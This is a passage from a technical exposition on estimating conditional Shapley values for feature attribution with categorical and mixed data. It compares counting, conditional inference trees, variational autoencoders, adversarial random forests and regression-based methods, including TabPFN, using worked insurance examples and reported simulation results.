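where $v(S)$ is computed at each individual's own known values. $V(S)$ rises towards zero as the known features predict the model's output better, and a feature's importance is its Shapley value in this game.

The estimator splits the data into three parts and fits a Gaussian copula to two of them at a time. For each individual in the remaining part, it adds features in 30 random orders and draws 20 samples per coalition. Squaring the error of an average of 20 noisy predictions would overstate the loss, so Gnasso divides the samples into two batches of 10 and multiplies the errors of their averages. The noise in the two batches is independent, so it cancels on average. The mean across individuals is the estimated importance, and the variation between individuals gives the standard error.

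With 500 rows of independent Gaussian features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%. In a separate run at the same correlation, increasing the data from 500 to 2,000 rows lowered coverage for one of the features from 76% to 46%, because the standard errors shrank faster than the actual variation. When the true copula was not Gaussian, coverage was 80% and 88% for the two dependent features.

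The theory assumes that the features have a continuous density, which categorical columns don't have, and that the estimated copula converges to the true one faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of rows $n$ grows. Discrete features don't have a unique true copula for the estimate to converge to.

Gnasso does not say what a discrete version would require, but the proof suggests that it would need estimates of $v(S)$ whose errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and not necessarily a copula. The proof uses the copula only to obtain such estimates. That rate is enough because $f(X)-v(S)$ averages zero at every value of the known features, so an error in $v(S)$ affects the average loss only through its square. This holds for categorical features too. If all the features are categorical and the number of possible combinations is fixed, estimates based on simple frequencies have errors that shrink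 like $n^{-1/2}$, which is fast enough. Mixed features would need a separate argument, because exact matches on a continuous feature almost never occur.

Gnasso's bound on the error from a wrong copula would also have to change, because it measures the distance between the assumed copula and the true one. A discrete version could compare the joint distributions directly, or use the uniquely defined copulas of *The empirical discrete copula process*. Until this is done, running the estimator on integer codes could produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

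## Estimating the conditional distribution by counting, trees and generative models

Gaussian copulas and latent Gaussian variables still describe dependence through correlations, so neither can solve the exclusive-or example. Other estimators drop the Gaussian assumption and learn the conditional distribution of the unknown features directly from the training data. When every feature is categorical, they can do this just by counting how often each combination of values occurs.

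### Counting matching rows

Let $n(x_S)$ be the number of training rows that share the individual's known values, and let $n(x_S,z)$ be the number that also have the combination $z$ for the unknown features. The `categorical` approach in shapr estimates each conditional probability as a ratio of these counts and puts it into the sum that defines $v(S)$:

$$\hat v(S)=\sum_{z} f(x_S,z)\,\frac{n(x_S,z)}{n(x_S)}.$$

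This is the same as averaging the model's predictions for the matching rows. As Jullum and colleagues point out, the sum is exact given the frequencies, so it has no Monte Carlo noise.

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example also records whether each driver has had an accident. The table splits the 20 sports-car drivers by accident history, again with invented numbers.

| | City | Suburb | Countryside |
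|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 6 drivers, 180 dollars | 4 drivers, 150 dollars | 5 drivers, 120 dollars |
| Accident | 4 drivers, 230 dollars | 1 driver, 200 dollars | 0 drivers, 170 dollars |

For a driver with a sports car, an accident and an unknown region, five rows match:

$$\hat v(\{\text{car},\text{accident}\})=\tfrac45\cdot230+\tfrac15\cdot200+\tfrac05\cdot170=224.$$

If only the car is known, all 20 rows match and the average is 170, as before.

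Counting avoids the main errors of the Gaussian formulas. Renaming or reordering the categories doesn't change the estimate. An unknown category with a share of 1% gets 1% of the weight, whereas Gaussian samples almost never include it. Counting also handles interactions. In the exclusive-or example, every row with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=0$ has $X_3=1$, so the estimate of $v(\{X_1,X_2\})$ is 1, the correct value.

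### Sparse cells and rare categories

The figure of 224 dollars is based on five drivers. If 80% of all such drivers live in the city and the rest in the suburbs, the city share in a random sample of five has a standard error of 18 percentage points, which corresponds to about 5 dollars.

The empty cell is a bigger problem. The model predicts 170 dollars for a new driver who has a sports car, lives in the countryside and has had an accident. Counting gives $\hat v(\{\text{car},\text{region}\})=120$, because it assigns zero probability to the accident record that this driver has. If the data had a fourth feature, such as gender, the coalition of car, region and accident record would match no rows, and the formula would give 0/0.

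Cells quickly become empty as features are added. The largest simulation by Redelmeier and colleagues had ten features with four categories each and 1,000 training rows. There are $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations, so at least 99.9% of them are missing from the training data. Small coalitions are less of a problem because fewer values have to match. The table shows the average number of matches if the features are independent and all categories are equally common.

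| Known features | Number of coalitions | Average matches among 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 250 |
| 2 | 45 | 63 |
| 3 | 120 | 16 |
| 4 | 210 | 4 |
| 5 | 252 | 1 |
| 6 to 9 | 385 | less than 0.25 |

In 637 of the 1,022 coalitions, the average number of matches is at most one. Dependence between features concentrates individuals in fewer combinations, so typical individuals have more matches than this average and unusual ones have fewer.

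If the individual is one of the training rows, every coalition has at least one match, which hides the problem. When that row is the only match, the estimate is $f(x)$, as if the known features determined the prediction. Any feature added to such a coalition then appears to contribute nothing.

Adding a small number to every cell prevents division by zero. With one imaginary driver in each of the three accident cells, the estimate of 224 becomes 215. But this gives a sports-car driver with an accident a one-in-eight chance of living in the countryside. The data don't show whether that combination is rare or impossible, because a count of zero is consistent with both.

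A rare category makes the estimate imprecise only when the category is known. If 1% of 1,000 people belong to a category, any coalition that includes it has at most ten matches. If the predictions for ten matches have a standard deviation of 40 dollars, the standard error of their mean is about 13 dollars, and more computation doesn't reduce it.

Jullum and colleagues recommend the approach mainly for features with few categories because of computing time. Too few matching rows is often a tighter limit. Exact matches almost never occur with continuous features, so an estimator has to pool similar rows.

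### Conditional inference trees

Redelmeier and colleagues pool rows with a decision tree. For each coalition, they fit a tree that predicts all the unknown features jointly from the known ones. They use a conditional inference tree, which chooses its splits with significance tests and allows several response columns of different types. The estimate of $v(S)$ takes four steps.

1. Starting with all the training rows, test for each known feature $X_j$ whether the unknown features have the same distribution at all its values, $F(X_{\bar S}\mid X_j)=F(X_{\bar S})$. Combine the p-values into a single p-value for the hypothesis that this holds for every known feature.
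2. If the combined p-value is not below a threshold $\alpha$, stop and make this group of rows a leaf. Otherwise, choose the known feature with the smallest p-value.
3. Divide that feature's values into two sets, split the rows accordingly, and repeat the procedure in each half.
4. Find the leaf that contains the individual's known values. Sample training rows from it with replacement, put their unknown values next to $x_S$, and average the model's predictions.

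When a leaf has fewer rows than the requested number of samples, shapr uses each distinct row once and takes a weighted average.

Choosing the feature first, and then the split, matters for categorical data. Older tree algorithms such as CART try every combination of feature and split, which favours features that can be split in many ways. A binary feature has one possible split, but the 16 education levels in the census data can be divided into two sets in 32,767 ways, and some of these will look good by chance.

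In the insurance example with only the region known, the response is the type of car. Half of the city drivers have a sports car, compared with 17% in the suburbs and 10% in the countryside. The first split separates the city from the rest. The difference between the suburbs and the countryside has a p-value of about 0.4, so with $\alpha=0.05$ the tree stops there and pools 80 drivers, of whom 12.5% have a sports car. For a suburban driver with a sports car, this gives

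$$\hat v(\{\text{region}\})=0.125\cdot160+0.875\cdot80=90,$$

while counting gives 93.3. With $\alpha=0.5$, the tree splits again and agrees with counting. A larger $\alpha$ makes deeper trees, which have less bias but are more likely to overfit.

The same trade-off affects rare categories. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people are farmers, and that 70% of the farmers and 50% of everyone else own a van. If the only known feature is whether someone is a farmer, the p-value for the split is about 0.2. With $\alpha=0.05$, the tree doesn't split, so half of the samples it generates for a farmer include a van. Counting gives 70%, but this estimate is based on only ten people and has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

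If no test finds any dependence, the tree is a single leaf that holds all the training data. Sampling from it is the same as KernelSHAP's marginal sampling, which is correct when the features are independent. In Redelmeier and colleagues' simulations with three or four independent categorical features, no tree split, so the two methods gave identical Shapley values. This is odd, since they report using $\alpha=0.5$, and a test at that level should reject true independence about half the time. The threshold in the software may have been stricter. With five or more independent features, some trees did split, and the estimates were usually slightly worse than those from marginal sampling. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that a smaller $\alpha$ might help, but did not test it.

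Collapsing to a single leaf is a mistake when the dependence exists but the tests don't detect it. The tests check the known features one at a time, and in the exclusive-or example $X_3$ is independent of $X_1$ and $X_2$ separately. The tests therefore give no basis for a split, and without one the tree estimates $v(\{X_1,X_2\})$ as 1/2, the same wrong value that the Gaussian formulas give. A chance split on $X_1$ would correct this, because $X_2$ then determines $X_3$ in each half. Such a split happens about half the time with $\alpha=0.5$ and about one time in twenty with $\alpha=0.05$. More ordinary interactions are easier to detect. If $X_3$ is 1 only when both coin flips are 1, each flip alone is related to $X_3$, and with enough data the tree finds both splits.

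Categorical columns need no encoding, and leaving them unencoded is safer. In the earlier example where $B$ marks region b, a tree that receives the region as a category can separate b from a and c, which gives the correct value of 10. If the regions are coded as 1, 2 and 3, a test for linear association detects no association, because the covariance between these numbers and $B$ is zero.

The main cost is that every coalition needs its own tree. Ten features require 1,022 trees and twenty require more than a million.

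### A variational autoencoder for every coalition

A single neural network can replace all these trees if it accepts any set of known features. In *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022) used a variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), which other researchers had designed to fill in missing data.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a row of data into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a row. In a variational autoencoder, both produce probability distributions instead of single values. VAEAC samples the unknown features for a coalition as follows.

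1. The masked encoder takes the known values and a list of the unknown features. It returns a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code $z$, and the software draws $z$ from the corresponding Gaussian.
2. The decoder takes $z$ and information about the known features. It returns a distribution for each unknown feature, and the software draws a value from each.

For a categorical feature with $L$ categories, the decoder returns $L$ scores, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities:

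$$P(\text{category } l)=\frac{e^{w_l}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}e^{w_k}}.$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for city, suburb and countryside become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each draw is a single category. The encoders use one-hot encoding internally, but the Shapley calculation does not treat the dummy variables as players.

For a continuous feature, the decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation, so the Gaussian is back, though in a much weaker role. It describes the feature only for a fixed code. Because the code varies from sample to sample, the overall distribution is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, which can approximate any smooth density:

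$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=\int p_\theta(x_{\bar S}\mid z,x_S)\,p_\psi(z\mid x_S)\,dz.$$

Here $\psi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the masked encoder and the decoder.

### How VAEAC is trained

Training hides some of the features in complete rows and adjusts the weights to make the hidden values more probable. Ideally, it would maximise the logarithm of the integral above, but that integral has no convenient formula. VAEAC therefore uses a third network during training, the full encoder, which takes the whole row, including the hidden values. With weights $\varphi$, it supplies a lower bound:

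$$\log p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\varphi(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x_{\bar S}\mid z,x_S)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\varphi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\psi(z\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the city is hidden and the decoder gives the true city a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is −0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is −0.11. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the full encoder's distribution of codes is from the masked encoder's. Without this penalty, the full encoder could pass the hidden values to the decoder through the code. Reconstruction would then be accurate in training but fail afterwards, when only the masked encoder is available.

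The inequality holds because its two sides differ by another Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the full encoder's distribution of codes and the one that the other two networks imply for the complete row. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Counting also maximises a log-probability, but it fits a separate parameter for every combination of categories. VAEAC shares its weights across all combinations and coalitions, so it can give a sensible estimate for a combination with no training rows if the data are regular enough.

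In their smaller simulations, Olsen and colleagues used a network with 18,724 weights and trained it on only 100 rows in some runs. They defend this by noting that each row can be masked in $2^M$ different ways. The network performed well in those runs, but masking does not add individuals, so a category with ten members still provides data on only ten people.

By default, each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden during training, so every coalition is equally likely. With 100 features, 96% of the masks leave between 40 and 60 features known. KernelSHAP draws coalitions of those sizes only about 8% of the time, while about 20% of its draws have a single known or a single unknown feature. Most of the training therefore uses coalitions that matter little. Olsen and colleagues fixed this by drawing masks in proportion to how often each coalition occurs in the sample used for the Shapley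 values, which greatly improved accuracy in their simulations with 50 or more continuous features.

Using one model also saves time when there are many features. With 100 mixed features and 1,000 sampled coalitions, explaining 500 individuals took about 40 hours of processor time with conditional inference trees and four to five hours with VAEAC. VAEAC can also train on rows with missing entries by keeping those entries hidden.

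### Adversarial random forests

A single adversarial random forest also covers every coalition, but it is built from decision trees and needs less tuning than a neural network. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

It starts by shuffling each column separately, which destroys all dependence between features, and training a random forest to distinguish the real rows from the shuffled ones. To tell them apart, the trees have to split on patterns that only the real data contain. It then generates new artificial rows from the leaves and trains a second forest to distinguish these from the real ones. This repeats until the accuracy falls to 50% or less, which indicates that the features are roughly independent within each leaf.

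The estimated distribution is a mixture over the leaves. Leaf $l$ has weight $\pi_l$, its share of the real data, and within it each feature has its own simple distribution $\hat p_{lj}$. Conditioning on known values changes only the weights:

$$\pi'_l=\frac{\pi_l\prod_{j\in S}\hat p_{lj}(x_j)}{\sum_k \pi_k\prod_{j\in S}\hat p_{kj}(x_j)}.$$

Leaves where the known values are common therefore gain weight. To produce a sample, the method draws a leaf using these new weights, then draws each unknown feature separately from its distribution in that leaf.

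Suppose a single tree divides the 100 insured drivers into a city leaf with 20 drivers and another leaf with the remaining 80. For a driver with a sports car, the city leaf gets a weight proportional to $0.2\cdot0.5=0.1$ and the other leaf a weight proportional to $0.8\cdot0.125=0.1$, so each ends up with one half. That is correct, because half of the sports-car drivers live in the city. Within the other leaf, 37.5% of the drivers live in the suburbs and 62.5% in the countryside, whatever their car, so

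$$\hat v(\{\text{car}\})=0.5\cdot200+0.1875\cdot160+0.3125\cdot120=167.5.$$

The true value is 170. The error comes from the dependence between car and region that remains inside the second leaf.

Deeper trees would remove that dependence, but Blesch and colleagues warn that very small leaves produce samples with little variation. The minimum number of rows per leaf controls this balance.

Blesch and colleagues used the forests to test how much a model's overall performance depends on a feature, not to compute Shapley values. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) brought the forests into Shapley software with the R package *xplainfi*. It computes conditional SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance) values, which divide a model's overall predictive performance among the features instead of explaining individual predictions. Users can choose between a Gaussian sampler, conditional inference trees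 and adversarial random forests, and only the Gaussian sampler is limited to continuous features.

The choice is recent and there is little evidence about it. Burk and colleagues compared their conditional SAGE values with those of another package, but they used the Gaussian sampler because both packages offer it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurate the forests are. They also decline to report confidence intervals for SAGE because nobody has established how often such intervals contain the true value.

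*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, for regression rather than sampling.

### Impossible rows from pasted values

When counting finds an exact match, the completed row is a real row from the training data. The other methods can combine known values with unknown values that don't fit them. With a conditional inference tree, the mismatch comes from coarse leaves. If a leaf of the census data holds everyone under 30, a 17-year-old can receive the education of a 29-year-old with a doctorate. The unknown values are still consistent with one another, because they all come from the same person.

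As with marginal sampling, the estimate then depends on predictions for impossible rows. In the example where $B$ equals 1 in region b and 0 elsewhere, suppose a tree pools regions b and c because there are too few rows to separate them. For an individual in region b, half of the samples then have $B=0$. The estimate is 5 for a model that predicts $10B$. It is 10, the correct value, for a model that ignores $B$ and predicts 10 whenever the region is b, even though the two models agree on every possible individual.

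VAEAC and adversarial random forests can also produce unknown values that contradict each other, because they draw each unknown feature separately once the code or the leaf is fixed. In the exclusive-or example with $X_1=1$ known, exactly one of $X_2$ and $X_3$ must be 1. The samples are valid if the code indicates which one, but half of them are impossible if it carries no information about $X_2$ and $X_3$. Impossible samples are hard to rule out completely with softmax, because it never gives a category a probability of exactly zero.

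Instead of pasting, one can average the model's predictions for the complete rows in a leaf, leaving each row's known features unchanged. Every row is then real, but the individual's known values affect the estimate only through the choice of leaf. For the suburban driver whose leaf also includes the countryside, this gives 87.5 dollars, while pasting gives 90 and the true value is 93.3. Pasting is closer here because it keeps the suburban prices. Averaging complete rows is a simple form of regression, which predicts the model's output from the known features, and a more flexible regression can recover the price difference between the two regions.

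## Estimating the conditional expectation directly by regression

One can estimate the conditional expectation directly by running the model once on every training row and fitting a regression that predicts the model's output from the known features alone. This avoids having to model the conditional distribution of the unknown features or sample from it.

When only the region is known in the insurance example, the regression has the predicted prices for the 100 drivers as its response and the region as its only predictor. A least-squares fit with a separate constant for each region returns the average predicted price in that region. For the suburbs this gives the correct average of 93.3 dollars, whereas the tree that pooled the suburbs with the countryside gave 90 dollars.

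### Why least squares gives the value function

The earlier argument that a conditional mean has the smallest mean squared error also applies when the quantity to predict is the model's output. Write $v(X_S)$ for $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]$. The error $f(X)-v(X_S)$ averages zero at every value of the known features, so for any other function $g(X_S)$ of them,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(X_S))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(X_S)-g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

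Only the last term depends on $g$, and it is zero when $g=v$. A regression that minimises squared error against the model's predictions therefore estimates $v(S)$. The proof requires the predictions to have finite variance but requires no assumption about the features, which can be continuous, categorical or mixed.

The regression is fitted only to real individuals, so the model's behaviour on impossible rows can't affect the estimate. The two models for which pasting gave estimates of 5 and 10 agree on every possible individual, so the regression uses the same data for both and produces the same estimate.

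Categorical features need no special formula either, as long as the regressor accepts them. If it has a separate parameter for every combination of known categories, least squares returns the average prediction in each combination, the same result as counting. Other regressors pool combinations in different ways. In the example where $B$ marks region b, a linear regression on the codes 1, 2 and 3 still fits a flat line and returns 3.33. A regression tree can split the codes at 1.5 and 2.5 and return the correct value, 10.

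A regressor that is too simple can reproduce the errors of the Gaussian formulas. When the explained model is linear, a linear regression of its predictions on the known columns gives the same $v(S)$ as the Gaussian formula, because both use the best linear predictor. In the exclusive-or example, the linear regression returns 1/2 instead of 1. Adding the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$ as a predictor corrects this error.

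The response has to be the model's prediction, not the outcome it was trained to predict. Chen and colleagues object to methods that retrain a model on the outcome for every coalition, because those models are unrelated to the model being explained. The objection does not apply if the model is perfect, meaning that $f(x)$ equals the average outcome for individuals with features $x$. Averaging $f$ over the unknown features then gives the average outcome given the known ones, so both regressions have the same target.

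*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tests this on survey data about drug use. A random forest used answers to ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. For each of the 1,024 coalitions of features, the researchers then trained a new forest on the recorded outcome. Dividing the accuracy of these forests among the features gave much the same importances as conditional Shapley values for the original forest. A poor model would not show such agreement. Using predictions as the response also allows the regression to use rows with no recorded outcome.

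### One regression per coalition

Separate regression fits a new regressor for each coalition. The fit for coalition $S$ uses the known columns of every training row and the model's prediction for that row:

$$\bigl\{\,x^{(i)}_S,\;f(x^{(i)})\,\bigr\}_{i=1}^{n}.$$

Evaluating the fitted regressor at the individual's known values gives $\hat v(S)$. Only the predictors change between coalitions, so the model needs to run just once per training row.

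Regression requires far fewer model calls than sampling. In simulations with eight continuous features, Olsen and colleagues explained 250 predictions using 1,000 training rows. Sampling 250 completed rows for each coalition and prediction required 15,875,000 calls to the model, while regression required 1,000. After training, the most accurate of the separate regressions produced all 250 explanations in half a second. The Gaussian method took 37 minutes, mostly because the explained model was slow to run.

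Training is the slow step. For the 254 coalitions, it took less than a second with linear regression, about six minutes with CatBoost (a boosting method for decision trees), and almost an hour with random forests.

shapr implements both kinds of regression, as `regression_separate` and `regression_surrogate`. According to Jullum and colleagues, users can choose any regression method in the R package parsnip or supply their own.

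### One regression for all coalitions

Surrogate regression fits a single regressor for all coalitions. Most regressors need a fixed number of inputs, but the number of known features varies by coalition. Olsen and colleagues therefore copy each training row once per coalition, replace the unknown values with 0, and add an indicator for each feature that is 1 when the feature is unknown.

For example, the model predicts 150 dollars for a driver with a sports car (coded 1), in the suburbs (category 2) and with no accident (coded 0). This driver contributes six rows.

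| Known features | Car | Region | Accident | Car unknown | Region unknown | Accident unknown | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 150 |
| Region | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 150 |
| Accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| Car, region | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 150 |
| Car, accident | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| Region, accident | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

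The first and fifth rows show why the indicators are necessary. Their first three entries are the same, but the 0 for accident means "unknown" in one row and "no accident" in the other.

The table has $n(2^M-2)$ rows. With 1,000 training rows, that is 254,000 for eight features and 65.5 million for sixteen. Olsen and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried the method on census data with 30,000 training rows and 14 features, which gives a table of 491 million rows. Using a random sample of the table's rows avoids this.

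Sharing one regressor across coalitions should help when data are scarce. Jullum and colleagues point out that separately trained regressors can't share information, even though similar coalitions pose similar problems. But the shared task is harder, especially for a simple regressor. In the earlier example, the model is $10x_1$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The second feature should have a coefficient of 8 when it is the only one known and 0 when the first is known too. A linear surrogate has a single coefficient for both cases, so it must get at least one wrong.

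Neural networks are more flexible, and they don't need the full table because they can draw a new coalition for each row during training. The network in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* replaces unknown values with a number that never occurs in the data, so it needs no indicators. On the drug survey, where all ten features are binary, its mean squared error against the forest's predictions was 0.0441. Counting gave 0.0436, the lowest possible error for these data. By the identity above, the difference of 0.0005 is the mean squared error in $v(S)$, so the network's typical error was about two percentage points. A variational autoencoder scored 0.0536 and marginal sampling 0.0634, so their typical errors were about 10 and 14 points.

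### The conditional expectation network

In *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, Richman and Wüthrich (2023) developed a surrogate network for mixed features. They took the idea from finance, where analysts value certain options by replacing nested simulations with a regression. They trained the network on three copies of the original rows.

1. The first copy leaves every feature known, and the response is the model's prediction for that row.
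2. The second copy masks every feature, and the response is the model's average prediction $\mu_0$.
3. The third copy masks each feature independently with probability 1/2, and the response is again the model's prediction for the original row.

Training minimises the average squared error over all three copies. The network learns the conditional averages from the third copy. It learns from the other two to return $f(x)$ when all features are known and $\mu_0$ when none are, so the Shapley values add up to $f(x) - \mu_0$. If the explained model is a neural network with the same layout, training can start from its weights.

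Masking a continuous feature means replacing it with a fixed value. Let $m$ be the row that contains the mask values of all the features. If the features are all continuous, a real individual could happen to have exactly these values. The network would then have to return $f(m)$ for that individual and $\mu_0$ for a row with nothing known, although the two inputs are identical. Richman and Wüthrich avoid the conflict by choosing $m$ so that

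$$f(m)=\mu_0.$$

In practice, they standardise the continuous features, find the training rows whose predictions are within 0.1% of the average, and use the one closest to the origin as the mask. They also tried a mask far from most of the data, with every value set to 2. In theory, a large enough network should work equally well with either mask, but the distant one made training harder.

This choice of $m$ solves the problem only for the row with nothing known. Suppose the mask value for age is 45. For a 45-year-old driver, the input is the same whether age is known or masked, so adding age to a coalition never changes the network's output. This driver's Shapley value for age is therefore zero, although the true conditional Shapley value generally isn't. Because the network's output changes smoothly, drivers close to 45 may also get values that are too close to zero. The indicators that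 Olsen and colleagues use would prevent this.

Categorical features don't have this problem. Richman and Wüthrich represent each category by an embedding, a short list of numbers learned during training. For a feature with $K$ categories, they add a category $K+1$ for "unknown", whose embedding starts at zero. No real individual belongs to this category, so the network can always distinguish an unknown category from a known one. The embeddings don't require the categories to be ordered, and masking the whole feature at once keeps it a single player in the Shapley game.

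Embeddings also need few columns. The French insurance data that Richman and Wüthrich used have 11 vehicle brands and 22 regions, so one-hot encoding would use 33 columns. Embeddings with two numbers per category use four columns and have 70 weights in total, including those for the unknown categories.

### Results on French motor insurance

The data cover 678,007 motor liability policies and nine features. The model being explained is a neural network that predicts how often a driver makes a claim. A complete augmented table would have about 346 million rows, while three copies of the data would have about two million.

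Richman and Wüthrich first checked the two ends of the range on policies kept out of training. The table gives the Poisson deviance in hundredths. This measures error for counts, so lower is better.

| Features known | Explained model | Conditional expectation network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.445 | 25.446 |
| All | 23.849 | 23.847 |

The network matches the model both with no features and with all features. The deviance is 6.70% higher with no features than with all of them. This gap is small because most of the variation in claims is random.

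They then measured how much each feature contributes to closing that gap. Masking only the driver's bonus level, which depends on the driver's accident record, raised the deviance by 4.50%. Masking only population density raised it by 0.04%, and masking only the area code lowered it by 0.01%. Density and area code look useless here because they are almost duplicates, so either can replace the other. Richman and Wüthrich also divided the gap using Shapley values. Density and area code then received similar shares, which led them to conclude that the model needs one of the two.

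A feature's contribution also depends on the order in which the features become known. The driver's age reduced the deviance by 0.89% when it came before the bonus level and by 0.65% when it came after, because the two features carry some of the same information.

For one 20-year-old driver, conditional and marginal Shapley values differed sharply. French drivers start at a bonus level of 100%, and each year without an accident lowers it by five points, so reaching the minimum of 50% takes at least ten years. Marginal sampling nevertheless pairs an age of 20 with low bonus levels, and it gave the bonus level a large attribution based on predictions that cannot be checked against data. For another driver, with an ordinary combination of age and bonus level, the two methods gave similar values.

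There is less evidence that the network's estimates are accurate for coalitions between the empty and the full one. For the coalitions that contain only age or only the bonus level, Richman and Wüthrich compared the estimates with the average prediction at each value and found a close match. They did not check larger coalitions this way, and they did not test the network on simulated data with known Shapley values. Using the network to divide the deviance among the features for 1,000 policies took only about a minute on an ordinary laptop.

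### How often to mask

Richman and Wüthrich's masking makes all coalitions equally likely, as does the default training of the variational autoencoder. They defend this by pointing out that every coalition appears in the KernelSHAP regression, although the weights there are very unequal.

Other networks are trained on coalitions sampled in proportion to their weights. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* uses the weights in the Shapley formula. If we pick a feature at random and draw a coalition of the others with these weights, every size from zero to $M-1$ is equally likely. *FastSHAP* (2021), which introduced a network that predicts Shapley values directly, uses the KernelSHAP weights to train its surrogate. The next table compares the three schemes for nine features, as in the French data.

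| Number of known features | Masking with probability 1/2 | Shapley formula | KernelSHAP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 0.4% | 11% | none |
| 1 or 8 | 4% | 22% | 41% |
| 2 or 7 | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| 3 or 6 | 33% | 22% | 18% |
| 4 or 5 | 49% | 22% | 17% |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the choice of coalition probabilities would make no difference, because $v(S)$ minimises the squared error for each coalition separately. The network fits the common coalitions best when data are limited. If all coalitions are equally likely, the region is the only known feature in one masked row in 512. That is about 1,300 of the 678,007 rows, and a region with 1% of the policies would appear in about 13 of them. The network can still learn about that region from larger coalitions.

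The evidence is mixed on which scheme is better. Sampling by weight helped the variational autoencoder when there were many features. But in simulations with eight features, Olsen and colleagues found that a network trained with a masking probability of 1/2 usually beat one trained with Shapley weights. Their network also used indicators and trained on each coalition together with its complement, so the masking probabilities may not explain the improvement.

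### A pretrained network instead of training

Separate regression with a neural network normally takes too long, because every coalition needs a new round of training. TabPFN makes it practical because it can make predictions for a new table without changing its weights. It takes the training table, its responses and the new rows as a single input, and returns predictions for the new rows. Its pretraining on synthetic datasets lets it infer the relationship between features and response from the table itself, which is called in-context learning.

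For each coalition $S$, Olsen and Christensen give the same TabPFN network only the columns in $S$, with the explained model's predictions as the response. With eight features, 1,000 training rows and 250 individuals, the 254 coalitions took 64 seconds on a graphics card. Averaging eight slightly different runs, TabPFN's default, took 210 seconds and was hardly more accurate in that simulation.

TabPFN can also handle missing values, so an even simpler approach is to supply the full training table once and mark the individual's unknown features as missing. Olsen and Christensen tried this, and it was among the weakest methods in their comparison. They suspect that the synthetic datasets contained too few examples in which whole columns were missing. Every row of the training table includes the car, region and accident record, so the table doesn't provide an example of a price when the region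 is unknown either.

Masking features in the training table as well supplies such examples, and it improved the results considerably. But TabPFN 2.5 accepts only 50,000 rows by default, and all the coalitions share them. Each coalition therefore gets 197 rows with eight features, 49 with ten and three with fourteen. To give each coalition more rows, Olsen and Christensen tried a separate table for each coalition size. With eight features, there are 70 coalitions of size four, so each gets 714 rows. This was more accurate than a single table, but separate regression remained the best way to use TabPFN overall.

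An enterprise version accepts up to a million rows, though predictions get slower as the table grows. Olsen and Christensen suggest training a tabular network on examples with entire columns missing, which would need to be done only once.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) also applies TabPFN to coalitions, but in causal inference, to measure how strongly each background variable distorts the estimated effect of a treatment. Each coalition is again a new regression with the network's weights frozen.

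### Underfitting and the choice of regressor

If the regressor can't represent $v(S)$, more data won't remove the error. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations with continuous features, separate linear regression was the most accurate method when the explained model was linear and the features were dependent. It performed poorly after they added two interactions to the model. Regressions that add up one smooth curve per feature did well until the model contained nonlinear interactions.

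Olsen and colleagues therefore recommend a regressor of the same form as the explained model, such as boosted trees for a random forest. When they explained a random forest, separate CatBoost regressions did very slightly better than a smooth regressor. TabPFN did worse on a random forest than on smooth models.

This rule is only a guide, because averaging can change a model's form. Richman and Wüthrich give the example of a model that multiplies the effects of its features:

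$$f(x)=\exp\Bigl(\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_jx_j\Bigr).$$

If the last feature is unknown, the conditional average is

$$v(S)=\exp\Bigl(\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\beta_jx_j\Bigr)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta_MX_M}\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The last factor depends on how the features are related in the population and can have any shape, so a regressor of the same form as $f$ may be too simple. If the known features are all categorical, $v(S)$ is a table with one entry per combination of categories, so the regressor's ability to represent interactions between them matters and smoothness doesn't.

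Olsen and colleagues found that tuning usually made regressors more accurate. Tuning doesn't require the true $v(S)$. The first term of the identity doesn't depend on the regressor, so the regressor with the lowest squared error on new rows is also the closest to $v(S)$. These rows must not come from the training data, because a very flexible regressor can memorise $f(x)$ for the rows it was trained on, whichever features are known.

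### Rare categories

Many regressors include a penalty that pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. With a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$, a category with $n$ rows keeps only $n/(n+\lambda)$ of its difference from the average.

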